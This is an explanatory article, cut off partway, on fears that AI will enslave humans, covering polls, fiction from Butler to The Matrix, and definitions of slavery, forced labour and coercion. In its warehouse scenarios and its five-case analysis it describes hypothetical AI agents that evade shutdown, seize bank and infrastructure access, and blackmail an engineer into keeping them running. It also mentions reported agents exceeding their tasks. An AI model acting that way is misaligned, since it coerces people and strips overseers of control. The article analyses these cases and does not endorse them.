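# Fears that AI will enslave humans, and how they differ from loss of control

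## What people mean when they say AI will enslave us

People use the phrase "AI will enslave us" for several different fears. Some fear that machines will force humans to work. Others fear that employers or governments will use AI to extract more from workers, or that people will no longer be able to earn a living or run their affairs without AI. Still others imagine a machine intelligence that governs humanity and has no use for human labour. Any of these claims could be true without the others, so someone who finds one absurd may still have good reason to worry about another.

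Strictly, enslavement means exercising powers like those of ownership over a person. In public debate, people often use the word more loosely, for almost any loss of freedom to machines or their owners.

### Some terms from AI research

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, using tools such as a browser or a payment account. A chatbot that only lists the trains to Leeds is not an agent, but a system that compares them, buys the ticket and enters the trip in a calendar is. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of such systems, notes that no definition is widely accepted and relies on typical features, including long-term planning and the ability to affect the world with little or no human mediation. Veiga (2026), in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, explains that an agent "goes rogue" when it acts beyond the task it was given, and reports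 that the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed cases in July 2026.

Some fears about enslavement depend on superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that outperforms humans at practically every intellectual task, while others require nothing more advanced than scheduling software.

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend, and it can arise without anyone's malice. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin. During training the coin was always in the same spot. When the researchers moved it, the agent ignored the coin and went to the old spot. Small mismatches like this are unsurprising, as *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out, and an AI would have to be much more strongly misaligned to strip humanity of its power.

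Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human control and people cannot readily regain it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes two ways this could happen. AI systems may actively undermine the measures meant to contain them, or people may passively cede control. It describes the evidence so far as limited to particular component capabilities and well short of proof that current systems could cause a full loss of control. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), AI would first have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown.

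### Who is the master, and what does the master take?

Most of what people say about enslavement by AI can be sorted by two questions. The first is whether the master would be an AI or the people who own and run AI. Speakers often leave this open, because a sentence such as "AI will control our lives" makes sense either way. But people disagree sharply about the answer. In the University of Cambridge's *This idea must die*, a Cambridge professor of natural language processing sees no technical basis for talk of AI taking over and considers the entrenchment of global inequality a bigger risk.

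*AI Can Destroy Humanity. But Why Would It?* (Cashmore, 2026) traces the image of a machine uprising to people projecting onto AI human emotions and drives that machines do not have. This is a fair objection to stories in which a machine craves mastery. It has less force against misalignment, since the agent in the coin experiment ended up in the wrong place without any emotions, because its goal was slightly different from the one its trainers had in mind. The objection does not apply to human masters, because humans do have these drives.

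Fears of enslavement also differ in what the master takes. It might take labour, meaning a person's hours and effort, or income, meaning either a share of what the person produces or the chance to earn a living at all. It might also take decisions. Bengio and colleagues' definition of human autonomy is a useful measure of that loss. They say people have autonomy when they can make up their own minds about what to believe and what to aim for, can act accordingly without improper pressure from others, and have real options for changing their situation. The largest possible loss is all say over the future, meaning people's collective ability to change the course they are on.

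These losses do not always occur together. A trafficker who locks a worker in a workshop takes the worker's labour, income and most of their decisions, but does not change humanity's say over its future. Humanity could also lose that say while many people still chose their own food, friends and hobbies, and some of them might not notice for a long time.

### Four readings

Two possible masters and four possible losses make eight combinations, and real cases can mix them. But most statements about enslavement by AI have one of four meanings.

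Taken most literally, the phrase means that an AI will force people to work. The Oxford zoologist Tim Coulson fears something like this. In *Oxford University professor predicts AI will 'enslave humanity like animals'*, Hohmann reports that Coulson suggests AI might first ask people for help with jobs it cannot do and eventually force them to pedal to generate its electricity. An AI could have a motive to do this only while human labour was useful to it.

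In another reading, the work is still forced or underpaid, but the masters are people who use AI to force others to work or to exploit them. Exploiting someone means taking unfair advantage of their weak position, possibly with their consent. Pim Haselager, a professor of AI, comes close to this view in Vox's *When it comes to AI, we are a bit like children*. Reminded that he said in 2017 that people should fear how humans treat each other more than an artificial superintelligence, he stood by it, mainly because he does not expect machines with genuine understanding, sentience and general intelligence any time soon. His worry is broader than work, but it is also about what people do to each other, and it shows that someone can doubt the whole idea of superintelligence and still have something to fear from AI.

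Others mean that people will come to rely on AI, or on its owners, for their income, services or judgement, without anyone having to threaten them. In *AI and the false consciousness trap*, the economist Yanis Varoufakis (2026) writes, "The cage will be made of comfort, not coercion", with the technology's owners as the keepers. He calls the result slavery, in the looser sense of the word. Some statements fall between this reading and the literal one. For example, Stock remarks in *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!* that people already toil willingly to build whatever AI needs.

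In the last reading, an AI rules people whose labour it does not need. Gray (2026), in *AI will dissolve civilisation as we know it*, describes the nightmare of a planet ruled or destroyed by a superintelligence indifferent to the species that invented it. Jones (2026), in *Will You Be AI's Pet?*, begins with a gentler example, his two dogs, who are descended from wolves, are well fed and healthy, and "do no work or chores". Jones is fond of his dogs, but the ruled have no say in either case. It is harder to decide whether this is slavery in the strict sense than it is for dependence, because an owner can own something without ever using it.

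### One warehouse, changed step by step

Suppose a woman picks orders in a warehouse. A handset shows her the next shelf and how many seconds she has to reach it. Software records her pace, ranks her against her colleagues and draws up next week's shifts. This is algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor, rate, pay or dismiss workers. She may hate it and tell her family that she is a slave to the machine. But she took the job for the wage, she can quit, and her employer is legally responsible for how the software treats her, so none of the four readings fits yet. People chose these targets and can change them. The journalist Sarah O'Connor takes a broadly similar view in *The real risk of AI* (Engelsberg Ideas, 2026), arguing that we still have control over how automation shapes our lives.

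Now suppose that the employer keeps her passport and warns her that he will call the immigration police if she leaves before paying off a recruitment fee. The software raises an alarm whenever her handset crosses the site boundary. The employer is now using AI to force her to work, but the threat comes from him, and the wrong would be much the same if he replaced the software with a foreman and a locked gate. In a milder case, she has her passport back and owes nothing, but the warehouse is the only employer in town, and the software uses her shift history to estimate the lowest pay rate she will accept. The employer is still exploiting her, though nobody is threatening her.

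In another version of this case, there is no abuse, but robots do the picking and the woman loses her job. She lives on a monthly payment from the company that owns the robots, and she banks, rents her flat and books her doctor through an assistant run by the same company. She has more free time than before and perhaps more comfort, and nobody forces her to do anything. But she has become dependent on the company and has lost an old means of defence. If the company halves her payment, she can complain, but without a job she has no labour to withhold.

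In the next case, the warehouse has no owners. An AI agent runs it from its own bank accounts, and nobody can switch the agent off. The robots can do everything except clear jammed conveyor belts, so the agent offers the woman good money to do that, and she accepts. So far, only her employer is unusual. Then the agent tells her it will freeze her bank account unless she turns up the next day. The AI is now forcing her to work, which required both a task the robots could not do and a hold over her that she could not escape.

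Finally the robots learn to clear the belts, and the agent stops threatening the woman because it no longer needs anything from her. It may house her in comfort or ignore her. But neither she nor any parliament can now change what the warehouse, the farms, the power grid or the banks do. The agent rules without needing human labour, so someone who looked only at the woman's working hours would think she had been freed.

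In another variation, the AI agents running every warehouse in the country fail in a way that no engineer can repair, and the shops run out of goods. People have lost control of something vital, but nobody has enslaved them in any sense of the word. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humans can lose control through sufficient disruption by AI even if no AI gains control.

### Why the difference matters

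Each reading leads to different expectations about the world, and each calls for different protection.

| Reading | What one would expect to see | Safeguards that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| An AI forces people to work | AI systems that still need human hands or human legal standing, and that have some hold over people; less pressure as robots improve | Limits on agents' access to money and infrastructure; reliable means of shutting them down |
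| People use AI to force or exploit work | Abuse concentrated where workers are already weak, with no need for further advances in AI | Labour inspection, freedom to leave and to organise, rules for algorithmic management |
| People depend on AI or its owners without force | Shrinking bargaining power and a few suppliers that nobody can do without, with little open conflict | Wider ownership, a legal right to an income, real alternatives to switch to |
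| An AI rules people whose work it does not need | Human choices that no longer affect large outcomes, even where people live well | Refusal to build systems that nobody could overrule; research on alignment and control |

A safeguard against one danger can be useless against another, or can make it worse. Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people intend, which is a sensible defence against an AI that would enslave people itself. But in the warehouse with the confiscated passport, the software already does what the employer intends, and better alignment with his wishes would only help him confine the worker more reliably. An off switch protects people from an agent that stops following its instructions, but it doesn't protect the woman who lives on the company's monthly payment if the company controls the switch. Labour inspectors can fine an employer but have no obvious way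 to fine an agent that no state controls.

Some protection against a machine master comes from ordinary decisions that companies make today. Bengio and colleagues list three features of an AI system's surroundings that affect the risk of losing control: how critical the systems it works with are, what channels it has for affecting the world, and which actions it has permission to take. The agent in the warehouse could threaten to freeze the woman's bank account only because it had gained access to critical systems and the ability to act on them. If it had been limited to suggesting shift patterns for a manager to approve, it would have had much less to threaten her with.

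Evidence for one reading does not necessarily support another, either. In July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed cases in which agents went beyond their tasks. Those cases are relevant to whether developers can keep AI systems within bounds, but not to whether a warehouse underpays its staff. Similarly, proof that an employer used software to trap migrant workers would be grounds for prosecuting the employer, but it would not make AI any more likely to rule over humans.

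The time available to respond also differs. An inspector can look for confiscated passports this week, and economists can track the spread of dependence from year to year through wages and the market shares of a few firms. Rule by a superintelligence might leave no time to respond, because people might no longer be able to act by the time anyone had clear evidence of it.

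## Where the fear comes from and how common it is

People have imagined machines enslaving humans since at least 1863. Writers, film-makers and a few scientists have retold the story since, usually with machines that began as servants. In recent polls, many Americans say they expect serious harm from AI, but pollsters have hardly ever asked about enslavement by AI.

### Butler's domesticated humans

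In June 1863 The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius". Its writer was Samuel Butler, a young sheep farmer who later became a novelist. Darwin had published his theory of evolution less than four years earlier, and Butler applied it to machinery. He wrote that clocks had given rise to smaller watches, just as some huge early vertebrates had left smaller descendants. He added that people were giving machines more and more power to regulate themselves, and concluded that humans were creating their own successors.

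Butler did not expect the machines that succeeded humans to be cruel. He thought humans would become to the machine what the horse and the dog are to humans, and would probably live better than they did in 1863. He was optimistic because machines would need people to feed them, repair them and above all build new ones. He conceded that machines might one day develop a way to reproduce by themselves, but he did not say how they would treat people after that. In the warehouse case, too, the woman's treatment depended on whether the machines still needed her.

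In his letter, Butler also complained that in his own time "more men are daily bound down as slaves to tend" machines. Those men had human employers, so this is slavery in the looser sense. Butler ended by calling for the destruction of every machine, and added that if people could not manage this, their servitude had already begun. This is a poor test of enslavement because it only shows dependence, which may be worrying for other reasons. People also depend on farming and could not give it up without mass starvation, but their crops do not own them.

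It is hard to tell how much of this Butler meant. The letter includes a passage on the courtship of steam engines, and he offered the subject to the local Philosophical Society free of charge. But he kept working on the idea. He recalled in a later preface to his 1872 novel *Erewhon* that the letter was the first part of the book he wrote. In the novel, the people of an invented country destroyed most of their machines long ago, and the narrator translates the old treatise that explains why.

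### From robots to batteries

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which gave us the word "robot", is mostly about the extermination of humans. The word comes from *robota*, Czech for the kind of forced labour that serfs owed to a lord. In the play, a company manufactures artificial workers and sells them around the world as cheap labour. The robots rebel and kill every human except one, a builder whom they spare because he works with his hands, as they do. He becomes the play's one human forced labourer when they order him to rediscover how to make robots. They need him because the only written instructions have burned and robots, like Butler's steam engines, cannot reproduce without human help.

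By 1997 Kevin Warwick, professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, was offering a similar picture as a forecast. *Come in humans, your time is up* (Warwick, 1997), which appeared the day after his book *March of the Machines* was published, briefly argues that humans dominate other animals because they are more intelligent, and that machines will overtake them. Warwick predicted that countries would give intelligent networks control of weapons, then be afraid to switch the networks off for fear of attack. Nobody would be able to switch off the internet either, because people would depend on it too much. Once machines reach a human level of intelligence, he wrote, humans must be ready for "a life of slavery, with human farms".

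The conclusion does not follow, even if every earlier step is right. The steps lead to machines that people cannot switch off, which is a loss of control, but they give no reason to think such machines would want to farm humans.

The book gives a reason that the article leaves out. Its 1998 paperback edition, retitled *In the Mind of the Machine*, describes the year 2050 in a passage that a reader copied out on a mailing list the following year. Machines keep people as general labourers because humans can follow simple orders, cross rough ground and climb into awkwardly shaped spaces. The machines castrate them and trim their brains to remove anger, depression and abstract thought. This would be enslavement in the strict sense, but the scenario assumes that machines capable of delicate brain surgery could not build a robot that climbs well.

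Salon's *Professor cyborg* (1999) summarised *The Matrix* (1999) as a future in which humans become "the slave race, serving as living batteries" for what used to be their desktop tools. The article presented Warwick as a scientist who thought the danger was real. He told the magazine that computer brains would be at least roughly as powerful as human ones within 20 to 30 years (between 2019 and 2029), and that he hoped to help people keep up by wiring human brains to computers. Humans make little sense as a source of energy, but the image has lasted. Tim Coulson's suggestion that AI might force people to pedal for its electricity is similar.

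### The slave who becomes the master

In these stories, people build machines to serve them, the machines become stronger than their makers, and the two sides change places. Butler drew on the relationship between people and their livestock, and Čapek drew on the one between lords and serfs, so audiences already knew what the stronger side does to the weaker one. This makes the story easy to believe, because the audience can assume that a machine would want whatever human masters have wanted, without having to work out its goals.

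The reversal also has an element of revenge. Enslaved people have needs and grievances, and they have often risen against their owners. Someone who thinks of an AI system as a conscious worker that its owner can copy, sell or delete may imagine what they would do in its place and expect it to revolt. Concern that AI systems are enslaved can therefore add to the fear that they will enslave us.

Finney (1999), in *Re: MEDIA: Professor cyborg*, replied to the mailing-list post about Warwick's labourers. He pointed out that people had suffered much the same treatment in the gulag and the concentration camps, that the villains had always been other people, and that a human dictatorship could do everything in Warwick's scenario. If machines ever became sentient, he added, people could just as easily force them to work and destroy them when they were no longer productive. He thought that detailed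 stories of machine cruelty served only to demonise machines.

Finney's historical argument is a good reason to worry about human masters, but a weaker reason to stop worrying about machines. No machine has ever been in a position to enslave anyone, so the lack of past cases is very weak evidence about whether one would.

Whether people wrong AI systems is also a separate question from whether AI systems will enslave people. An AI could suffer and never rebel, perhaps because its training had left it willing to serve, and one that had never suffered could still take control. Proof that AI systems are conscious would change what people owe them, but would not by itself make a revolt much more likely.

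### Jobs, judgement and control

In the latest poll, ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos asked 2,545 American adults from 9 to 13 October 2026 about the risks of AI's growth. The most common worry was hacking, at 73%, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, which carries ABC's account of the results. The poll also found that 65% saw a high risk of AI eliminating many jobs, and 62% saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI. Greater economic inequality was seen as a high risk by 54%, and human extinction by 33%.

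Democrats were 30 points more likely than Republicans to see a high risk of inequality (66% to 36%), but only 13 points more likely to see one of people losing the ability to decide for themselves (68% to 55%). Adults under 50 were more worried about that loss (67%) than the public as a whole.

Other polls also found that many people worry about work and control. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, in which 64% called the development of AI "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. One respondent, a truck driver from Minnesota, was mainly worried that self-driving trucks would take his job, but he also brought up *The Terminator*,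 which he remembered as a film in which robots killed everybody, and said "people relate to that".

Concern about jobs has grown quickly. In mid-March, 70% of the 1,397 adults Quinnipiac surveyed expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up 14 points from a year earlier (Birnbaum, 2026, *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them*).

AI entered the top ten in Chapman University's annual survey of American fears for the first time in 2026, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most*. The survey, conducted that spring, ranked AI harming the political process third and AI hurting the economy seventh. Corrupt government officials came first, as they do every year. Respondents were also more worried than hopeful about companies using technology to monitor employees, which is close to the experience of the woman with the handset in the warehouse.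 People who used AI a lot were less afraid of it, but the survey doesn't show whether using AI makes people less afraid or less fearful people use it more.

### How many people expect extinction?

How common the fear appears depends heavily on what pollsters count as a yes. ABC's 33% falls between the results of three other polls, described in Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things*, Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), and The Blaze's *Poll* (2026).

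| Poll and dates | Sample | Answer counted | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo/YouGov, 23–27 October 2025 | 1,770 adults | "Somewhat or very likely" that AI will destroy humanity | 53% | Android Central |
| The Argument, 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% | Jain |
| Politico/Public First, 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% | The Blaze |
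| ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos, 9–13 October 2026 | 2,545 adults | High risk of human extinction | 33% | The Pulse of NH |

Politico's 63% consists of 17% who thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% who saw a significant risk and 26% who saw a moderate one. Without the moderate group, the figure is 37%, close to ABC's. Roughly a third of Americans seem to think the danger is high, and many others don't dismiss it.

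Politico's poll began the day after Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for AI companies to slow down. Only 26% of respondents thought AI leaders were issuing such warnings as a marketing stunt, and 48% wanted to pause development (Landymore, 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*). But the warnings of September 2026 cannot explain the whole result, since eleven months earlier the Yahoo poll had found a majority expecting destruction.

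Question order does not seem to explain it either. In an earlier pair of polls, YouGov removed a question about AI becoming more intelligent than humans, moved another about pausing research, and first asked how likely humanity was to end from any cause. Concern about AI ending humanity barely changed.

Still, many people do not hold these views firmly. In the Yahoo poll, 61% thought it likely that AI "will never surpass human intelligence", while 63% thought it likely that AI would become too intellectually advanced for humans to control. At least 24% therefore called both likely, which is odd, though not strictly contradictory. The fear also has little political weight so far. Only 6% of the voters in Jain's poll named AI as one of their two top issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely without putting AI on that list.

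### The missing question about enslavement

No pollster appears to have asked a national sample in 2026 whether AI will enslave people. The nearest wording comes from Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans*, which reports a survey of 1,509 American adults from 30 July to 4 August 2025. Verasight asked, "How concerned are you about the following issues surrounding AI?" and listed "AI dominating humans" among them. About 69% were concerned about this.

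That figure includes 28% who were only "somewhat concerned", while 41% were very or extremely concerned. Someone can also be concerned about an outcome they consider unlikely, as people are about house fires. The survey did not define "dominating", so some respondents might have pictured a government run by machines and others a labour market in which humans could no longer compete.

An older British study, *Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019), came closer to testing reactions to the stories themselves. It presented a nationally representative sample with eight common narratives about AI, four hopeful and four frightening. Only two, AI making life easier and AI extending life, produced more excitement than concern. A quarter of respondents thought AI meant robots. The study predates ChatGPT, so it doesn't measure what Britons think now, but it shows that the public was uneasy before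 most people had talked to a chatbot.

Recent American polls show more about who people think the master would be. In its poll of 13 to 15 May, CBS News (2026) asked people whether they thought AI companies and developers were trying to encourage AI's use for each of four purposes. For "Replace human workers with AI" and "Give themselves more power", 78% said yes to each, compared with 71% for scientific and medical advances and 68% for making tasks easier. In a second CBS News poll, of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, most Americans worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, but even more worried that people would use it to harm others (*Will AI harm humans?*, 2026).

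The polls show public concern about three of the four readings of enslavement: people using AI against others (the CBS results), dependence on AI (ABC's question about decisions), and rule by AI (the questions about control and domination). None of the polls included a question about whether AI would make people work under threat, so nobody knows how many Americans share Coulson's fear in its literal form.

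## Slavery, forced labour, coercion and exploitation

Anyone asking the public that missing question would first have to choose a word for it. Slavery concerns how much power someone holds over a person, and forced labour concerns how someone gets work out of a person. Coercion can be used to make someone do anything, from signing a contract to keeping quiet. Exploitation concerns how two sides divide the gains from a deal, even one they both wanted.

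### Slavery

The Slavery Convention of 1926 defines slavery as the "status or condition" of a person over whom someone exercises "any or all of the powers attaching to the right of ownership". According to a later United Nations text, also titled *Slavery Convention*, a 1956 treaty and the 1998 statute of the International Criminal Court repeat this definition in substance.

An owner can sell a thing, lend it, use it, leave it to his children or destroy it. Someone who can do these things to a person holds that person in slavery, even where the law does not recognise people as property. The High Court of Australia took this view in 2008, when it restored the convictions of a Melbourne brothel owner over five women who had agreed to come to Australia and work off large debts. The definition of slavery also does not mention work.

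How much power over a person amounts to slavery is less clear. The treaty's definition covers "any or all" of the powers of ownership, but *Forced labour and related concepts*, a guide from the International Labour Organization (the UN agency for work), describes slavery as complete ownership, in which the owner decides whether a person goes to school, what work they do and whom they marry. The stricter reading is more sensible. Football clubs trade players for money, which looks like a power of ownership, but the players are not slaves, because they can retire whenever they want.

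In *Slavery and Social Death* (1982), the sociologist Orlando Patterson used the example of athletes to argue that property is a poor way to tell slaves from other people. In his account, a master dominates the slave permanently and by violence, the community treats the slave as having no honour, and the slave has lost every claim of birth, a loss Patterson called natal alienation. Slaves had parents and children, but no claim on them that anyone else had to respect, so a master could sell a child away from its mother. Patterson called the whole condition social death, because the slave existed for the rest of society only through the master.

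A person can be socially dead, in Patterson's sense, and still live comfortably. Some slaves of Roman emperors and Ottoman sultans held high office and had servants of their own, yet the ruler could take everything from them at will. Comfort under an AI would therefore not prove that people were free. But Patterson's definition is strict. People who rely on AI for income or advice keep their families and social standing, so calling them slaves is a loose use of the word.

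### Forced labour

The ILO's Forced Labour Convention of 1930 (United Nations, 1949) defines work or service as forced labour only if it is "exacted from any person under the menace of any penalty" and the person "has not offered himself voluntarily" for it.

The penalties listed in the ILO guide include violence, imprisonment, manipulation of debts, denunciation to the immigration police, dismissal, exclusion from future jobs, and deprivation of food or shelter. According to *Combating forced labour* (2025), a handbook by the ILO and the International Organisation of Employers, the threat of a penalty is enough, and the employer may direct it at a relative or colleague instead of the worker.

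Workers have offered themselves voluntarily only if they agreed freely, on true information, and remain free to leave. Better Work (2013), a programme that checks factories against labour standards, accepts that employers may ask for reasonable notice. The two elements overlap, because someone who agrees to work under a threat has not volunteered. The convention also exempts five kinds of compulsory work, within limits: purely military service, normal civic duties such as jury service, work by convicted prisoners under public supervision, work in emergencies, and minor communal services.

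Inspectors rarely hear an employer make a threat, so in 2012 the ILO published a booklet listing eleven signs of forced labour. Employers may deceive workers, take advantage of their vulnerability, threaten them, or use physical or sexual violence. They may also confine workers, isolate them from other people, keep their identity papers, withhold their pay or bind them with debt. The other signs are excessive overtime and abusive working or living conditions. Sometimes one sign is enough, but inspectors often need several. Terrible conditions alone don't prove forced labour, because people sometimes accept them when they can't find other work. The ILO revised the booklet in 2025 but kept the same signs. According to *The ILO's 2025 Forced Labour Indicator Update*, a comment from the inspection company Intertek, the new guidance puts more weight on whether workers can realistically leave.

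Forced labour and slavery can each exist without the other. The preamble to the 1926 treaty, as printed in the U.S. State Department's *Treaty Series No. 778*, refers to preventing forced labour from "developing into conditions analogous to slavery", which would make no sense if the two were the same. A government that makes office workers bring in the harvest by threatening their jobs imposes forced labour on people it does not own. Someone who owns a slave but keeps them idle practises slavery without forced labour.

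### Threats, offers and the baseline

The menace of a penalty is a form of coercion, and most modern work on coercion starts from an article that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* sets out his conditions. Roughly, one person coerces another if he wants to keep her from doing something and credibly tells her that he will make her worse off if she does it, and she refrains partly for that reason. On this account, coercing someone into working means keeping her from refusing. Nozick left out direct physical force, such as a guard dragging a prisoner to a cell. Kiener's encyclopedia article, also titled *Coercion*, counts such force as coercion of the body rather than the will.

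Many theorists after Nozick have held that threats coerce and offers do not. Both have the same form: "I will do this if you do that, and otherwise I won't." A proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave the recipient worse off than they would otherwise be, and an offer if it would not. Philosophers call this point of comparison the baseline. A robber who will shoot his victim if she keeps her purse is making a threat, because she would otherwise not be shot. A travel agent selling a holiday package is making an offer, because a customer who turns it down goes without the holiday, as he would have done anyway.

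Nozick's example of a slave owner shows how hard it can be to choose a baseline. The owner beats his slave every morning, then proposes to skip the next beating if the slave performs some task. The proposal is an offer compared with what usually happens, because it is an improvement, but a threat compared with what ought to happen, because nobody should be beating the man at all. Nozick's solution was to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers. The slave prefers the second, so the proposal counts as a threat.

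Michael Gorr wanted the recipient's preferences to settle every case. But people would prefer free electricity, and it would be odd to say that a power company coerces its customers by warning that it will cut off those who do not pay. Past experience is not a reliable baseline either. *Coercion* (2026), a course handout on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, gives the example of a merchant who raises his prices. His customers are worse off than before, but he has only made them a worse offer.

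Alan Wertheimer defined coercion using a moral baseline in a 1987 book that is still the usual starting point. Under his test, a proposal coerces someone if it would leave her worse off than she ought to be, usually by violating her rights, and if she has no reasonable choice but to give in. The second condition rules out trivial threats. Critics object that a police officer who shouts "Drop the gun or I'll shoot" is also coercing someone, though justifiably, and that Wertheimer's test has trouble accounting for this.

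For questions about enslavement, though, the moral baseline has a large advantage. Suppose machines had controlled the food supply for thirty years and fed only people who obeyed. Anyone who disobeyed would usually go hungry, so under a baseline of what usually happens, each new demand would count as a generous offer.

### Deals that are unfair to a willing partner

A person can be exploited without being threatened. Suppose a woman can earn £40 a day from odd jobs, and her work would be worth £200 a day to the only large employer nearby. Any wage between those figures leaves both of them better off, with a combined gain of £160 a day. At a wage of £45, she gains £5 and the employer gains £155. She accepts freely and sensibly, because £45 is more than £40. The deal is unfair because of how the gain is split, which reflects how badly she needs the job and how easily the employer could do without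 her.

There is no agreed measure of a fair split. In a later book on exploitation, Wertheimer compared the price with what a competitive market would produce. If several employers wanted the woman's labour, they would have to bid for it, and her wage might rise to £150. Many Marxists count all profit from hired labour as exploitation, so they would consider even £150 too low.

The employer chooses the terms when he hires her, and he can be at fault for them even if she is glad of the job. It may seem strange to blame him when he was free not to hire her, but the blame is for the terms, not for hiring her. Since she would be poorer without the job, there is good reason for caution about remedies. A ban on the deal would send her back to £40, while a second employer or a minimum wage could change the split.

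An employer normally has to guess that £40 is the lowest pay the woman would accept. At the warehouse, the only employer in town, the software estimated this figure and so removed most of the guesswork. An employer who knows it exactly can offer her £41.

### Wage slavery

Socialists and trade unionists in the nineteenth century called the wage worker a slave. Karl Marx argued that a worker can leave any one employer but cannot leave employers as a class, because he has nothing to live on except his wages. Defenders of American slavery also made the comparison. George Fitzhugh argued in 1857 that factory workers were slaves without masters, and worse off because nobody had a duty to look after them.

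The usual reply is that the freedom to leave makes a difference in kind. An owner can physically confine a slave, but an employer has to give a worker a reason to stay. A worker who quits keeps her children, her savings and her right to sue, and the possibility of quitting gives her bargaining power even if she stays. Frederick Douglass recalled that his first job after escaping slavery, loading oil on to a ship, was hard and dirty, but that he did it gladly because he was now his own master. In 1883 he nonetheless warned that a slavery of wages could be only a little less crushing than the kind he had escaped.

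Nozick defended wage labour by arguing that a worker who must choose between a bad job and hunger still chooses voluntarily, as long as everyone who narrowed his options had a right to act as they did. In *Coercive Wage Offers* (1981), Zimmerman starts from the idea that coercion is wrong because it undermines freedom, and seeks a test for it that doesn't depend on rights. Suppose an employer offers a destitute man on an island a job that pays just enough to live on. The man is better off taking it, but if the employer has been stopping people from building boats, Zimmerman compares the job with what the man could have had on the mainland and concludes that the offer is coercive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the disagreement may be largely about words, since the real coercion lies in stopping people from building boats.

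The freedom to quit is a good reason not to call a job slavery, but how much power it gives a worker depends on where else she can work. It gives her much more power when she has ten possible employers than when she has one. If a single AI ran every company in the country, she could quit her job, but any other company she joined would be run by the same AI.

### Five cases

The table gives a verdict on the simplest version of each case. Small changes can alter it.

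| Case | Notion that it meets | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm deactivates a courier's account | Exploitation, if the pay was unfair | Ownership, and work that he did not volunteer for |
| A worker's only alternative to an AI-run employer is hunger | Exploitation, if the terms are unfair | Ownership, and a threat, since the AI did not cause the hunger |
| An AI agent blackmails someone | Coercion, and forced labour if it demands work | Control over the victim's life as a whole |
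| A user gladly obeys a chatbot | None | Ownership, a penalty and an unfair gain |
| Machines feed a population and ask nothing of it | Slavery, if they control people as an owner would | Work, and any demand |

Deactivating the courier's account ends his work, so it doesn't force him to keep working. The threat of deactivation could more plausibly make his work forced labour, because the ILO counts dismissal and exclusion from future jobs as possible penalties. *Forced Labour and Human Trafficking* (Andrees, 2008) explains that the nature of the working relationship is irrelevant to forced labour, so the platform can't defend itself by calling him self-employed. But he took the work freely and can stop at any time, and it is ordinary commerce to warn people that they must do the job to keep it. This changes if the platform demands something it has no right to. As a rule of thumb, the ILO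 booklet treats overtime beyond the legal limit, under threat of dismissal, as forced labour. If the law limits the courier's hours and the algorithm deactivates anyone who refuses to exceed them, he may be a forced labourer.

The hungry worker's case depends mainly on why she is hungry. Lacking other ways to make a living is not in itself forced labour, according to the same booklet, and Kiener notes that almost all theorists think coercion requires a coercer. If the AI had blocked her applications for every other job, she would be like the man on the island. If it withheld food that was hers by right until she worked, that would be forced labour. The philosopher Joan McGregor would call even the simplest version coercion, because the worker has nowhere else to turn and the employer takes advantage of its power to decide whether she suffers serious harm. McGregor's view probably matches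 how the worker would feel, but it blurs the difference between an employer who caused a famine and one who arrived during it.

The blackmail case is the clearest of the five. Suppose an AI agent tells an engineer that it will publish his private messages unless he leaves it running. He has a right to keep them private, so the agent is threatening to make him worse off than he is entitled to be. If it threatens to report a real crime instead, the moral baseline awkwardly implies that the threat is legitimate, because reporting a crime wrongs nobody. Some theorists therefore add that a threat is also illegitimate when it ties a legitimate act to an improper demand. The case would be forced labour only if the agent demanded work, such as copying its files to another server, and the engineer did it. Whether the threat excuses what he does is a separate question, and the answer may depend on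 how serious the wrong is.

The user who gladly obeys a chatbot may hand over more of his decisions than the courier or the engineer does. His gladness does not rule out slavery, since a slave can be content. What happens when he stops matters more. If he can close the app without consequences, nobody is forcing him to continue. False promises would invalidate his consent, but a chatbot that tricked him into unpaid work would not have forced him to do it unless he also faced some penalty for refusing. The company behind the chatbot could also exploit him, for instance by charging him an outrageous price for companionship when he is lonely. Otherwise, his situation is closer to dependence, or to domination, which means being subject to a power that could interfere with him at will.

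If machines fed a population that did no work, there would be no forced labour. If they also took nothing from people and made no demands, there would be no exploitation or coercion by threat, though a locked fence would still be physical coercion. The people could still be slaves, because slavery does not require work. If the machines decided where each person lived, who had children and who kept them, they would be exercising an owner's powers, and people would have lost their claims of birth, a loss Patterson thought essential to slavery. People would not be slaves if the machines only delivered food and left them to run their own lives.

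### Could an AI be an enslaver?

In law, only persons can own things, meaning humans and bodies such as companies and states, and an AI system is something they own. This might suggest that an AI could not enslave people, because it cannot legally own them.

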